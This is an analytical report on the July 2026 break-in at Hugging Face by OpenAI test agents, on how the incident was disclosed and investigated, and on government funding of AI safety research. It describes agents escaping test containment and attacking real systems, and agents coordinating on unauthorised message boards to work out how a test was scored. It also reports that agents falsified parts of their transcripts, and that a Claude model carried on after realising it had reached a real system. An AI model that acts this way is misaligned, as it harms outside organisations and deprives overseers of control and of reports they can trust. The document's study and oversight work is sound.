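The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but the company did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. OpenAI describes what followed in its technical report of 26 August. On 19 July an alert about its research systems led staff to a store of files that included Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Hugging Face therefore had a good chance of tracing the attack to OpenAI without help.

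OpenAI (2026) admitted its role on 21 July, under the headline "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions. On 25 July Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI updated its account several times over the next month. On 26 August it published its technical report with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). METR and Redwood released their own findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026).

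| Date | Account | What it added | What it corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent system had broken in | Nothing; it was the first account |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The agents were OpenAI's and were taking an internal test | The attacker was no longer unknown |
| 28 July | OpenAI, in an update | The agents had also used four accounts on other services | The "pre-release model" was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release |
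| 5 August | OpenAI, at the Black Hat security conference | Agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and had gone on attacking OpenAI's own systems after 13 July | The trouble was neither new in July nor over when the attack on Hugging Face ended |
| 26 August | OpenAI, in its technical report | Staff had seen warning signs from late May | OpenAI had not caught the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening |
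| 26 August | METR and Redwood | About 1,200 agents had used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack | The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, not to steal answers |

OpenAI went public quickly, a day after it connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, but its first account was flattering. It wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The later timeline shows that the alert came six days after the attack had ended and three days after Hugging Face had told the public. The agents' later activity inside OpenAI's own network triggered the alert.

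The August documents also show that OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June security staff traced suspicious activity to the same hacking test and recognised that agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the break-in.

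OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board in early July. If so, what the responders learned on 27 June had not reached those leaders by then. The timeline in the public summary leaves out the 27 June alert, which appears only in the longer technical report. The two documents also differ on how much OpenAI was at fault. In the summary, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it wrote "could have".

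METR's correction about the motive affects what a developer should do next, because hiding the test's answers better would not have stopped the agents. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system would disqualify them for using an unintended method. OpenAI gave a similar explanation in its own summary that day.

More came out after the two reports. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive on 9 September, Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic US senator, cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. He also cited an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". METR had hinted at this in a footnote, writing that several researchers it spoke to had described a general tendency among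 these models to set up such message boards since at least May.

### How independent was the investigation?

METR and Redwood agreed the terms with OpenAI on 29 July. Two METR employees and one from Redwood would investigate seven questions about the models, their instructions, what they did and why, whether they hid it, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. METR's scope did not include checking whether OpenAI had chosen the right start date, and nearly all the material METR reviewed was from 7 July or later.

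As usual, METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. The original plan allowed two days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators reported gaps in their data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. They started with about 285 transcripts (records of what single agents did and reasoned) and ended with about 1,300. To check completeness, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

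OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation. The private report had more than 100 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. As a safeguard, the report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

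The day before the agreement, METR had published a proposal for how such investigations should work. It wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations into the worst ones. The investigations would establish what the agents were trying to do and what in their training caused the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access METR thinks investigators would need, which is far more than METR was given.

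| METR's proposal | What METR got from OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model, which OpenAI had locked away |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most of them missing small parts |
| Staff interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data to find the cause | Out of scope |
| A judgement on whether the planned fixes would work | Out of scope |
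| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR's proposal allows for narrower first investigations that give the public basic facts quickly, and the August report fits that description. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data and retraining to see whether the behaviour disappears, which nobody could do in six days.

The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR says it took some time to catch some of these agents' errors and probably missed others. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, producing 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the last batch, so its analysis may have been too lenient. The transcripts were not entirely reliable either, because agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of them.

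Blumenthal objects that OpenAI dictated the terms and provided data on only one week. The claim about the data is roughly right, though the agreed period was 18 days. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by the news site Common Dreams, say that as far as they know, everyone who has examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

METR acknowledges this dependence. It writes that it needs good relations with companies and did not want to discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that both concerns affected its drafting and redaction decisions. It still stands by its findings, describes OpenAI as very forthcoming, and calls the exercise an excellent precedent.

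The report is largely credible on what the agents did in that one week. OpenAI gave the investigators more data when they asked for it, and the investigators describe the limits of their evidence in detail. The critics are right about the larger question of OpenAI's own conduct. The report's scope excluded who knew what in May and June and why testing resumed in July, so the public has only OpenAI's account of both. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI says that CrowdStrike, a security company, validated key findings, but OpenAI had hired CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers.

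One of the unchecked claims is that OpenAI's monitoring system, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. A later test of OpenAI's internal monitoring gives some reason for caution about this claim. In October, one METR employee and one Redwood employee reported that they had spent three weeks attacking it, and they found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates* page. They had much longer for this work than they had to examine the break-in.

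### How long did disclosure take?

Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and found six in which Claude models had reached real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. This is a failure rate of about one run in 23,500, unlike the counts in incident databases, but it applies only to these tests and to what the review caught.

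Anthropic's instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Claude's actions were therefore more excusable than those of OpenAI's agents. However, one Claude model, Opus 4.7, carried on after recognising that it had probably reached a real system. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April. By 10 September Anthropic had asked METR to investigate, but METR's list of publications up to 5 November shows no separate report on these incidents.

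The public record on Google and Meta comes mainly from METR's Frontier Risk Report, which documented 44 incidents in which agents at the major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some of the agents had escaped from test environments or tried to hide what they had done.

| Case | Date of event | Developer knew | Public | Event to public | Knowledge to public | First to disclose | Outside check |
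|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 10 days to OpenAI's admission | 1 day | Hugging Face | METR and Redwood; CrowdStrike |
| OpenAI: message board in training | From 12 May | About 26 May (one team) | 5 August | 85 days | About 71 days | OpenAI | Outside METR's scope |
| OpenAI: posts on German website | Not stated | By June, according to the researchers | By 9 September | Unknown | About two months or more | Outside researchers | The same researchers |
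| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Not stated | 30 July | 91–120 days from the earliest | Unknown | Anthropic | METR asked to investigate |
| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October, to the police | 2–3 months | 1–2 weeks | Anthropic | Unknown |
| Google, Meta and others: METR's 44 incidents | Not stated | Not stated | May | Unknown | Unknown | METR, with the companies' approval | METR |

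OpenAI took one day to disclose its part in an attack that the victim had already made public, and about ten weeks to disclose a message board that only its own staff could see. This difference is to be expected if the risk of exposure prompts companies to disclose. OpenAI could fairly reply that one team's observation in May did not mean the company understood the problem, but a company can always say this if its staff do not pass on what they notice.

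What the public learned also depended heavily on who held the records. Hugging Face could establish that an attack had happened and raise the alarm, but it could not determine why the agents did it. The researchers who found the German website needed no permission, because the agents had left their messages in public. Only the developers could search their own test runs, and most of what the public knows about the causes comes from them or from people they gave access to.

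### What officials demanded

Officials began by securing the evidence. Stan (2026) reported in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* that on 4 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all records of the break-in, including notes that an agent had left itself on escaping its controls. Such a demand does not make the records public, but it increases the risk to a company of deleting logs that may later matter in court. Alabama's attorney general, who joined the demand, also issued his own subpoena.

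In September two senators sent OpenAI questions within a day or so of each other. Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation and gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* that Hawley called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour. Blumenthal asked for answers by 24 September. He wanted a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation, and an explanation of any limits on what METR and Redwood could see. His questions covered much of what the investigators had agreed to leave out. On 30 September METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the Senate on the break-in and similar incidents across the industry.

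The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, went further on 14 October and subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The subpoenas ran to more than 50 pages each and covered marketing materials and privacy policies as well as the incidents, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. The FTC can compel answers, but it is looking for violations of that law rather than the reasons the agents behaved as they did. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* noted that the FTC declined to comment further on the investigation, so the public may not see what it obtains for a long time, if ever.

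Arnold and Llerena argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. This is a convincing remedy for the weaknesses of the August investigation, because METR could contribute its skills without needing the company's consent.

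On 23 July, after the break-in, two members of the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order the shutdown of powerful models. It would also require developers to report a short list of events, but only those that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The Hugging Face break-in began in a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that the break-in was exempt, even though the bill's sponsors cited it as an example of the danger. Six House members, possibly including some of the same ones, also proposed independent security audits by government-accredited auditors, according to a news report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the Kill Switch Act's sponsors.

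Democrats will soon control these inquiries. They won both houses of Congress in November and will gain the power to issue subpoenas on 3 January 2027, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) explain in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, but some oppose a single panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. Hawley's party will then be in the minority, so he will need Democratic support to compel any answers that OpenAI has not already given him.

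## What safety research does public money pay for?

Governments pay for some of the research needed to find better ways to test AI agents and keep them within their limits, because companies have too little reason to fund it. The congressional inquiries may establish who at OpenAI knew what, but they will not produce those methods.

Suppose a better method of catching misbehaving agents would cost $10 million to develop and save five developers $4 million each, or $20 million in total. A developer that paid for the method alone and published it would lose $6 million, while its four rivals would gain $4 million each. If a government paid for the method and published it, all five would benefit. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, applies this argument to AI. Its examples include AI-accelerated vaccine research and automated repair of software that runs critical infrastructure. Americans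 for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, claims that only the federal government can fund AI reliability research at the necessary scale.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic researchers publish a lot of foundational safety work, partly because it improves their products and helps with recruiting. Public money adds the most where no product depends on the result, such as comparing rival companies' models, setting common standards of measurement, or protecting people who aren't any company's customers.

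### Grants, institutes and contracts

Public money reaches safety researchers through competitive grants, government institutes with their own staff, and contracts. The route largely determines who can stop publication.

In a competitive grant scheme, researchers propose a project, specialists compare the proposals, and the agency funds the best ones. Grant holders normally publish without asking permission. Under a 1985 US presidential directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should use classification to control any that threaten national security. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of university computer science, requires grant holders to deposit their published papers in a free public archive.

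That rule doesn't cover results that never become papers. But the NSF lists the projects it funds in a public database and requires a short public account of each one's outcome. There is no list of safety experiments that researchers started and dropped, and this database is the closest substitute. Someone could use it to estimate how many funded safety projects led to no paper, though a single project may contain dozens of failed experiments.

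A government institute employs its own researchers, so its managers and ministers decide what to publish. If the institute tests an unreleased model, the developer usually has a say too, because it can set terms before handing over the model.

Under a contract, the agency specifies the research and buys the result. Standard US defence contracts forbid contractors from releasing unclassified information about the work without approval, unless it is already public or the Pentagon has agreed that the work is fundamental research. RAND does much of its government work under long-term contracts of this general kind.

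### The main programmes and their budgets

*Super Intelligence*, the NSF's overview of its AI funding, puts the agency's AI spending at more than $700 million a year. (In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The money covers AI of every kind, including its use in other sciences. The NSF's best-known safety programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, started in 2023 with $20 million, some of it from Open Philanthropy. Even if spent in a single year, that would be less than 3% of the agency's current annual AI spending. Other NSF programmes also support relevant work, so the share that goes to safety is unclear.

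The NSF's newer effort is AI Forge, developed with DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. GovSignals, the company whose website hosts the programme, lists four subjects: interpretability, control of AI agents, robustness against attack, and assurance, meaning evidence that a system will behave as intended. One question for researchers is whether people can detect an emerging failure early enough to act and then establish its cause, as investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to try to do afterwards. Universities can join without an existing federal contract, and the first round of applications has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*.

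The main US body that tests models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Sources give different figures for its budget. Federal Budget IQ quotes the instructions Congress attached to the 2026 budget, which gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and let it spend up to $10 million of that through CAISI. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $11.0 million for 2026 and a request for $28.0 million in 2027. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15 million by adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan from another government fund.

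Some of NIST's publications are foundational. In its guidance on the statistics of testing language models, NIST recommends that evaluators state the statistical model behind their analysis. It has also published a review of how organisations monitor AI systems after release, and announced a testbed that uses sequestered data, meaning test questions that developers cannot see in advance. The testbed could reduce the need for the private tests reported in system cards, which outsiders cannot repeat.

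The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is much larger than CAISI. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies about $80 million. Transformer says AISI has almost six times CAISI's $15 million, or a little under $90 million, and more than three times the staff. In July 2025 AISI also launched the Alignment Project, a grant scheme for alignment research, with just over £15 million. AISI has since announced 60 grants and a total of £27 million. That would average £450,000 a grant, within the usual range of £50,000 to £1 million given in the UK government's *The Alignment Project*.

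Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky long-term research, has budgeted £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI. An AI system would propose an action together with a mathematical proof that, in an explicit model of the world, the chance of harm stays below a stated limit. A separate, much simpler program would then check the proof. Such a proof would be far stronger evidence than any number of passed tests, but only if the model of the world is accurate. An accurate model is more plausible for an electricity grid than for a chatbot talking to millions of people.

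In 2024, Canada announced C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute. In 2025, the European Commission invited bids for contracts worth €9.08 million for technical help assessing the risks of general-purpose models, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

| Programme | Route | Amount | Period | What the amount covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, all AI | Grants | Over $700 million | Per year, 2026 | AI of every kind |
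| NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Grants | $20 million | Programme total, from 2023 | Safety research; includes philanthropic money |
| NIST, AI research | Institute | At least $55 million | Fiscal year 2026 | Measurement and standards, including CAISI |
| CAISI | Institute | $10–11 million; $28 million requested | Fiscal year 2026; 2027 | Model testing and guidance |
| UK AISI | Institute | About $80–90 million | Per year, 2026 | Testing and research; implied by comparisons with CAISI |
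| Alignment Project | Grants | £27 million | Total since July 2025 | Public, company and philanthropic money |
| ARIA Safeguarded AI | Grants and contracts | £59 million | Several years, from 2024 | Mathematical guarantees of safety |
| Canadian AI safety institute | Institute and grants | C$50 million | Five years, from 2024 | Research and testing |
| European Commission | Contracts | €9.08 million | 2025 tender | Technical help for its AI Office |
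| Open Philanthropy, for comparison | Private grants | About $40 million | Five months of 2025 | Technical safety research |

The rows do not add up to a meaningful total, because some are annual budgets and others cover several years, and NIST's figure already includes CAISI's money. The private figure is only a rough comparison. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy said it expected to spend about $40 million over five months on outside research projects, four times what Congress lets NIST spend through CAISI in a year. But that was a plan for one call for proposals, and many of the grants would pay for work over a longer period. CAISI's money pays for staff who can test unreleased models, which few grant holders will ever see.

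Companies probably spend more than either, but no comparable figure exists for them. To produce one, a developer would have to decide whether an engineer who trains a model to follow instructions counts as working on safety or on the product.

### What the UK institute learns from a test

UK AISI tests both models that anyone can use and models that only their developer has. In July 2026, it and CAISI examined Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Once the weights were public, anyone could download the model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, and nobody could recall it. The two institutes published their findings before 27 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models at cyber tasks, according to UK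 AISI.

The result was useful to people defending computer networks because it came before Kimi K3 became impossible to withdraw. It showed that the model would not give attackers anything better than the best American systems. It is less useful for judging safety, since a model can be weaker than the best systems and still help a criminal. Moonshot could hardly have prevented the test or suppressed the result, because the public could already use the model.

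AISI needed OpenAI's cooperation to test GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI had not yet released the model. Testing before release let AISI examine behaviour that would have been dangerous to discover later. OpenAI reported in its system card that Astra attacked targets outside AISI's simulated hacking exercises far less often when the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access.

The difference is too large to be chance, and developers can act on it by writing clearer instructions. The remaining risk is harder to estimate because only two attacks occurred in 500 runs with explicit instructions. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.4%. At the observed rate of 0.4%, a company that ran 100,000 such tasks would face about 400 attacks.

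Raconteur, a business magazine, reports the more general objection that safety institutes in different countries use different tests, so nobody can treat a result as a verdict on whether a model is safe. OpenAI and Anthropic have complained about differences between the British and American tests. The joint work on Kimi K3 partly addresses this, as does an international network of institutes, which has published a list of agreed practices and open questions and met in Seoul in July to continue the work. But if the tests were fully standardised, developers could train their models to pass them.

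Government safety tests can also cause the kind of harm they are meant to detect. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI disclosed this in an incident report and described how it was responding. Such an admission is less commercially damaging for AISI than it would be for OpenAI or Anthropic, but it could still embarrass a minister, so publishing the report is evidence that AISI will report its own failures.

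### The International AI Safety Report

Governments also pay for summaries of what is already known, such as the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern machine learning, chairs it, and AISI provides the secretariat. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. More than 30 countries, along with the EU, the OECD and the United Nations, nominated an advisory panel that commented on drafts. The writers, not the governments, decided the final content, and they do not recommend particular policies.

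The writers run no tests of their own on frontier models, so they depend heavily on what developers disclose. They mostly report what a company did separately from whether its concern was correct. For example, they note that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A careless reader could easily take this as evidence that the models do help novices, but it only describes what the companies failed to rule out. Two weeks after the report appeared, Hong and colleagues posted the null result of their laboratory trial.

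The report also warns that developers have reasons to withhold important information, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good performance before release is a poor guide to what happens afterwards. These warnings apply to much of the company evidence in the report itself. Its writers can tell readers to be cautious about an unverified claim, but they can't verify it.

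The February edition also came out before any of the year's known break-ins. Bengio's team had tried to keep the report more current by publishing two shorter updates in autumn 2025. A yearly synthesis is still a good way to learn what specialists agree on, but it comes out too rarely to keep up with what the newest models can do.

### Access by invitation

No US or British law requires a developer to let a government institute test its models before release. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the American agreements as voluntary, and UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also calls the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary. A company that disliked an institute's findings could ignore them, offer less time or a weaker version of the next model, or refuse testing altogether.

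However, developers have voluntarily given government testers more access than most outsiders get. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new testing agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, issued at the time, says developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses a request because of a safeguard, the tester learns little about what it could do for someone who got around that safeguard. Some of the testing can take place in classified facilities, where officials can use weapons information that no company is allowed to see.

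Companies have their own reasons to cooperate. An institute may find a flaw before criminals do, and a developer can tell nervous customers that its model was tested. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, OpenAI urged the administration to preserve CAISI's role. These incentives make cooperation likely when the findings are useful or flattering, but much less certain when a company is about to release a model it has doubts about.

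The EU has the strongest answer to this weakness. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it. US proposals are more modest. Transformer reports that a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require frontier developers to hire a licensed auditor but would not require them to follow the auditor's recommendations. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has long supported AI safety work and may share the outlet's enthusiasm for a stronger CAISI, but readers can easily check the draft's terms.

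### When the government changes its mind

CAISI's recent history shows how much a public institute depends on the politicians above it.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | The Trump administration turns the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI |
| April 2026 | The White House removes CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days |
| May 2026 | The Commerce Department takes down the announcement of three new testing agreements |
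| June 2026 | Officials tell CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models |
| Autumn 2026 | The centre becomes CAISSI, and the White House asks its officials to report informally to one of its offices |

The June instruction came while officials were carrying out an executive order that gave security agencies more influence over model testing, according to people who spoke anonymously to the Hindustan Times. The Kimi K3 assessment still appeared in July, and the centre helped write October's guidance on control incidents, which Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes as ten voluntary practices. The Associated Press's November report that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

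There is a gap in the model assessments that CAISI makes public. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. The assessments on NIST's recent news pages are of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, all from Chinese companies, and most American taxpayers don't use these models. CAISI has good reasons to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how to get around a safeguard would help attackers, but it could publish a general finding without those details.

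Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the administration forced the model offline, and that the results appear to have had little influence on the decision.

Bringing the centre closer to the president could give it more prominence and money, but officials who depend on the White House for both will find it harder to publish a result the White House dislikes. Writing the centre's duties into law would protect it better. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would do this and raise the centre's funding to $20 million. A law would make the centre harder to abolish or ignore, but it would need to include an explicit duty to publish to stop officials from silencing the centre.

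Working with a foreign partner is another partial protection, because if two governments run a test together, either may be able to publish the results. But Britain too has changed its institute's mandate. In 2025 it replaced "Safety" in AISI's name with "Security" and moved the emphasis towards crime and national security, and away from subjects such as bias.

### Proposed cuts and actual budgets

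The Congressional Research Service (2026) calculates that the US administration's budget request for 2027 would cut the science agencies, a group that includes NASA and the NSF, by 31.3%, to $22.8 billion. The NSF would get about $4.0 billion, less than half of its $8.75 billion for 2026, according to *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, an article from ASME, a society of mechanical engineers.

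Congress has refused such cuts before. The administration asked for $3.9 billion for the NSF in 2026, and Congress gave the agency more than twice that. A proposed cut can still do damage, because a university may hesitate to hire a researcher for three years if the grant programme might end after the first year.

Under the request, NIST's total budget would fall from $1,847 million to $854 million, or 54%. But $663 million of the 2026 total was for projects that members of Congress had chosen, often in their own districts, and most of the remaining cut would come from a programme that advises small manufacturers. The laboratories, which do the research, would lose 13.6%. CAISI's budget would grow two and a half times. The administration wants less public science overall and more testing of AI, especially of Chinese models and of threats to national security. The university researchers whose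 methods CAISI will need in five years would be among those who lose funding.

### Slow grants and shared funding

Governments also give out grants slowly. The Alignment Project took about seven months from its launch to the announcement of its first awards in February 2026, and most of the research was still to come. Frontier developers release several models in that time. The delay does little harm to work on basic methods, which will apply to later models too. One such method is a free tool from AISI's staff that adds test runs where a result is still uncertain and stops where it is stable. An institute with its own staff is the better choice for an urgent question about one model, as the assessment of Kimi K3 within 11 days of its release showed.

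Governments often share the cost of safety research with the companies whose products it concerns. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also support the fund, alongside philanthropies and the Canadian and Australian governments.

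OpenAI has a conflict of interest, because grant holders may find that its methods of training models don't work. It is unlikely to pressure a university researcher to change a result, and the researcher could cause a scandal by making the pressure public. The more realistic danger is that the fund favours questions its sponsors already like, such as how to improve current training methods, over questions such as whether companies should be training these models at all. Having many funders reduces this danger, since none provides most of the money, but several are AI companies with similar interests. The government could decline company money, but it would have to find the £5.6 million elsewhere or support roughly 12 fewer projects of average size.

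CAISI shares work as well as costs. In October 2026 Scale, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks, through a partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) says the test should help government agencies judge how risky a model is. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. The government gets a test it might not have had the staff to build, but part of the standard for judging Meta's models comes from a company Meta partly owns.

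## What does RAND contribute, and who pays for it?

RAND, the research organisation where Wei and Heim finished their study of incident reporting, has published on AI since the field's early years. Federal agencies provide most of its revenue, but private donors fund most of its best-known work on AI safety. After a friend sent him a RAND report on the dangers of AI, a sceptical columnist wrote in Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators* that RAND had always been "closely tied to the U.S. government".

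### From an Air Force contract to four research centres

RAND began in 1945 as a project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company, under a military contract to study intercontinental warfare. It was awkward for people working at an aircraft maker to advise the Air Force on which aircraft to buy, and in 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit organisation. It later took on civilian subjects such as education, and now has about 1,850 employees, according to *RAND Corporation*, an online encyclopedia article.

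RAND operates four federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), which are long-term research centres that outside organisations run for the government. Each has a different main sponsor: the Air Force, the Army, the Office of the Secretary of War (formerly of Defense) or the Department of Homeland Security. Federal rules let these centres see plans and company secrets that ordinary contractors could not. In return, the centres must avoid conflicts of interest and be open with their sponsors about their affairs. Sponsors commit for up to five years at a time and can renew.

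RAND mostly studies what clients and grant-makers ask it to. A client and RAND agree on a question, a budget and a timetable, and the researchers usually brief the client as they go. Specialists who did not work on the project then review the draft. *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026), a RAND report on how the cost of AI affects where people get it, includes the standard statement that all RAND research reports go through rigorous peer review. RAND organises that review itself, so it is less independent than a journal's, but most company reports get no outside review.

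RAND publishes much of its unclassified work free online. Officials check defence work for secret or sensitive material before RAND publishes it. Classified reports go only to readers with security clearance, and some unclassified advice stays with the client. The best-known secret document RAND held was the Pentagon's history of the Vietnam War, which became public in 1971 only because a RAND analyst, Daniel Ellsberg, had copied it. Readers of RAND's website therefore see an unknown share of its findings, and the smallest share of its military work.

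### Dreyfus and the alchemists

RAND had an early chance to suppress an unwelcome finding about AI. Allen Newell and Clifford Shaw were working at RAND when they wrote some of the first AI programs with Herbert Simon. In 1964 Paul Armer, who ran RAND's computing work, brought in the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to assess the field. Dreyfus gave a talk at RAND that August and turned it into a paper comparing AI research to alchemy.

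Much of *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) is about failures that researchers had not reported. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus pointed out that the chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. He accused them of keeping silent while admirers spread the belief that it played well. He found the same pattern in machine translation, on which five government agencies had spent about $16 million in ten years. Researchers had solved the easy problems quickly and assumed the hard ones would follow.

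Armer had expected an impartial critic and was surprised by the attack, according to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, another encyclopedia article. He delayed publication but eventually decided that "a conclusion you didn't like was no reason not to publish it". The paper is dated December 1965, 16 months after the talk.

However, RAND issued the work in a series of papers that it reproduced "as a courtesy to members of its staff", with a note that the views were the author's own and not those of RAND or its sponsors. Armer's decision shows that a critic could publish at RAND, but RAND did not endorse the critic's conclusions as its own research.

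The reaction outside RAND was fierce. Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) drafted a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter headed "Liars?" on whether Simon had hidden his difficulties. Simon called Dreyfus's arguments "garbage" (Rose, 1985, *The Black Knight of A.I*), though by then many researchers had conceded that Dreyfus was partly right. He was right that the field had oversold its progress, but much less right in predicting that harder kinds of intelligent behaviour would need an entirely different sort of computer. A program at MIT beat him at chess in 1967, and digital computers now play chess better than any human.

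### Where $469.7 million came from

RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The figure excludes money passed on to subcontractors and research that RAND initiated itself.

| Source | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of War and other national security agencies | 82.1 | 17.5% |
| Department of Health and Human Services | 72.6 | 15.5% |
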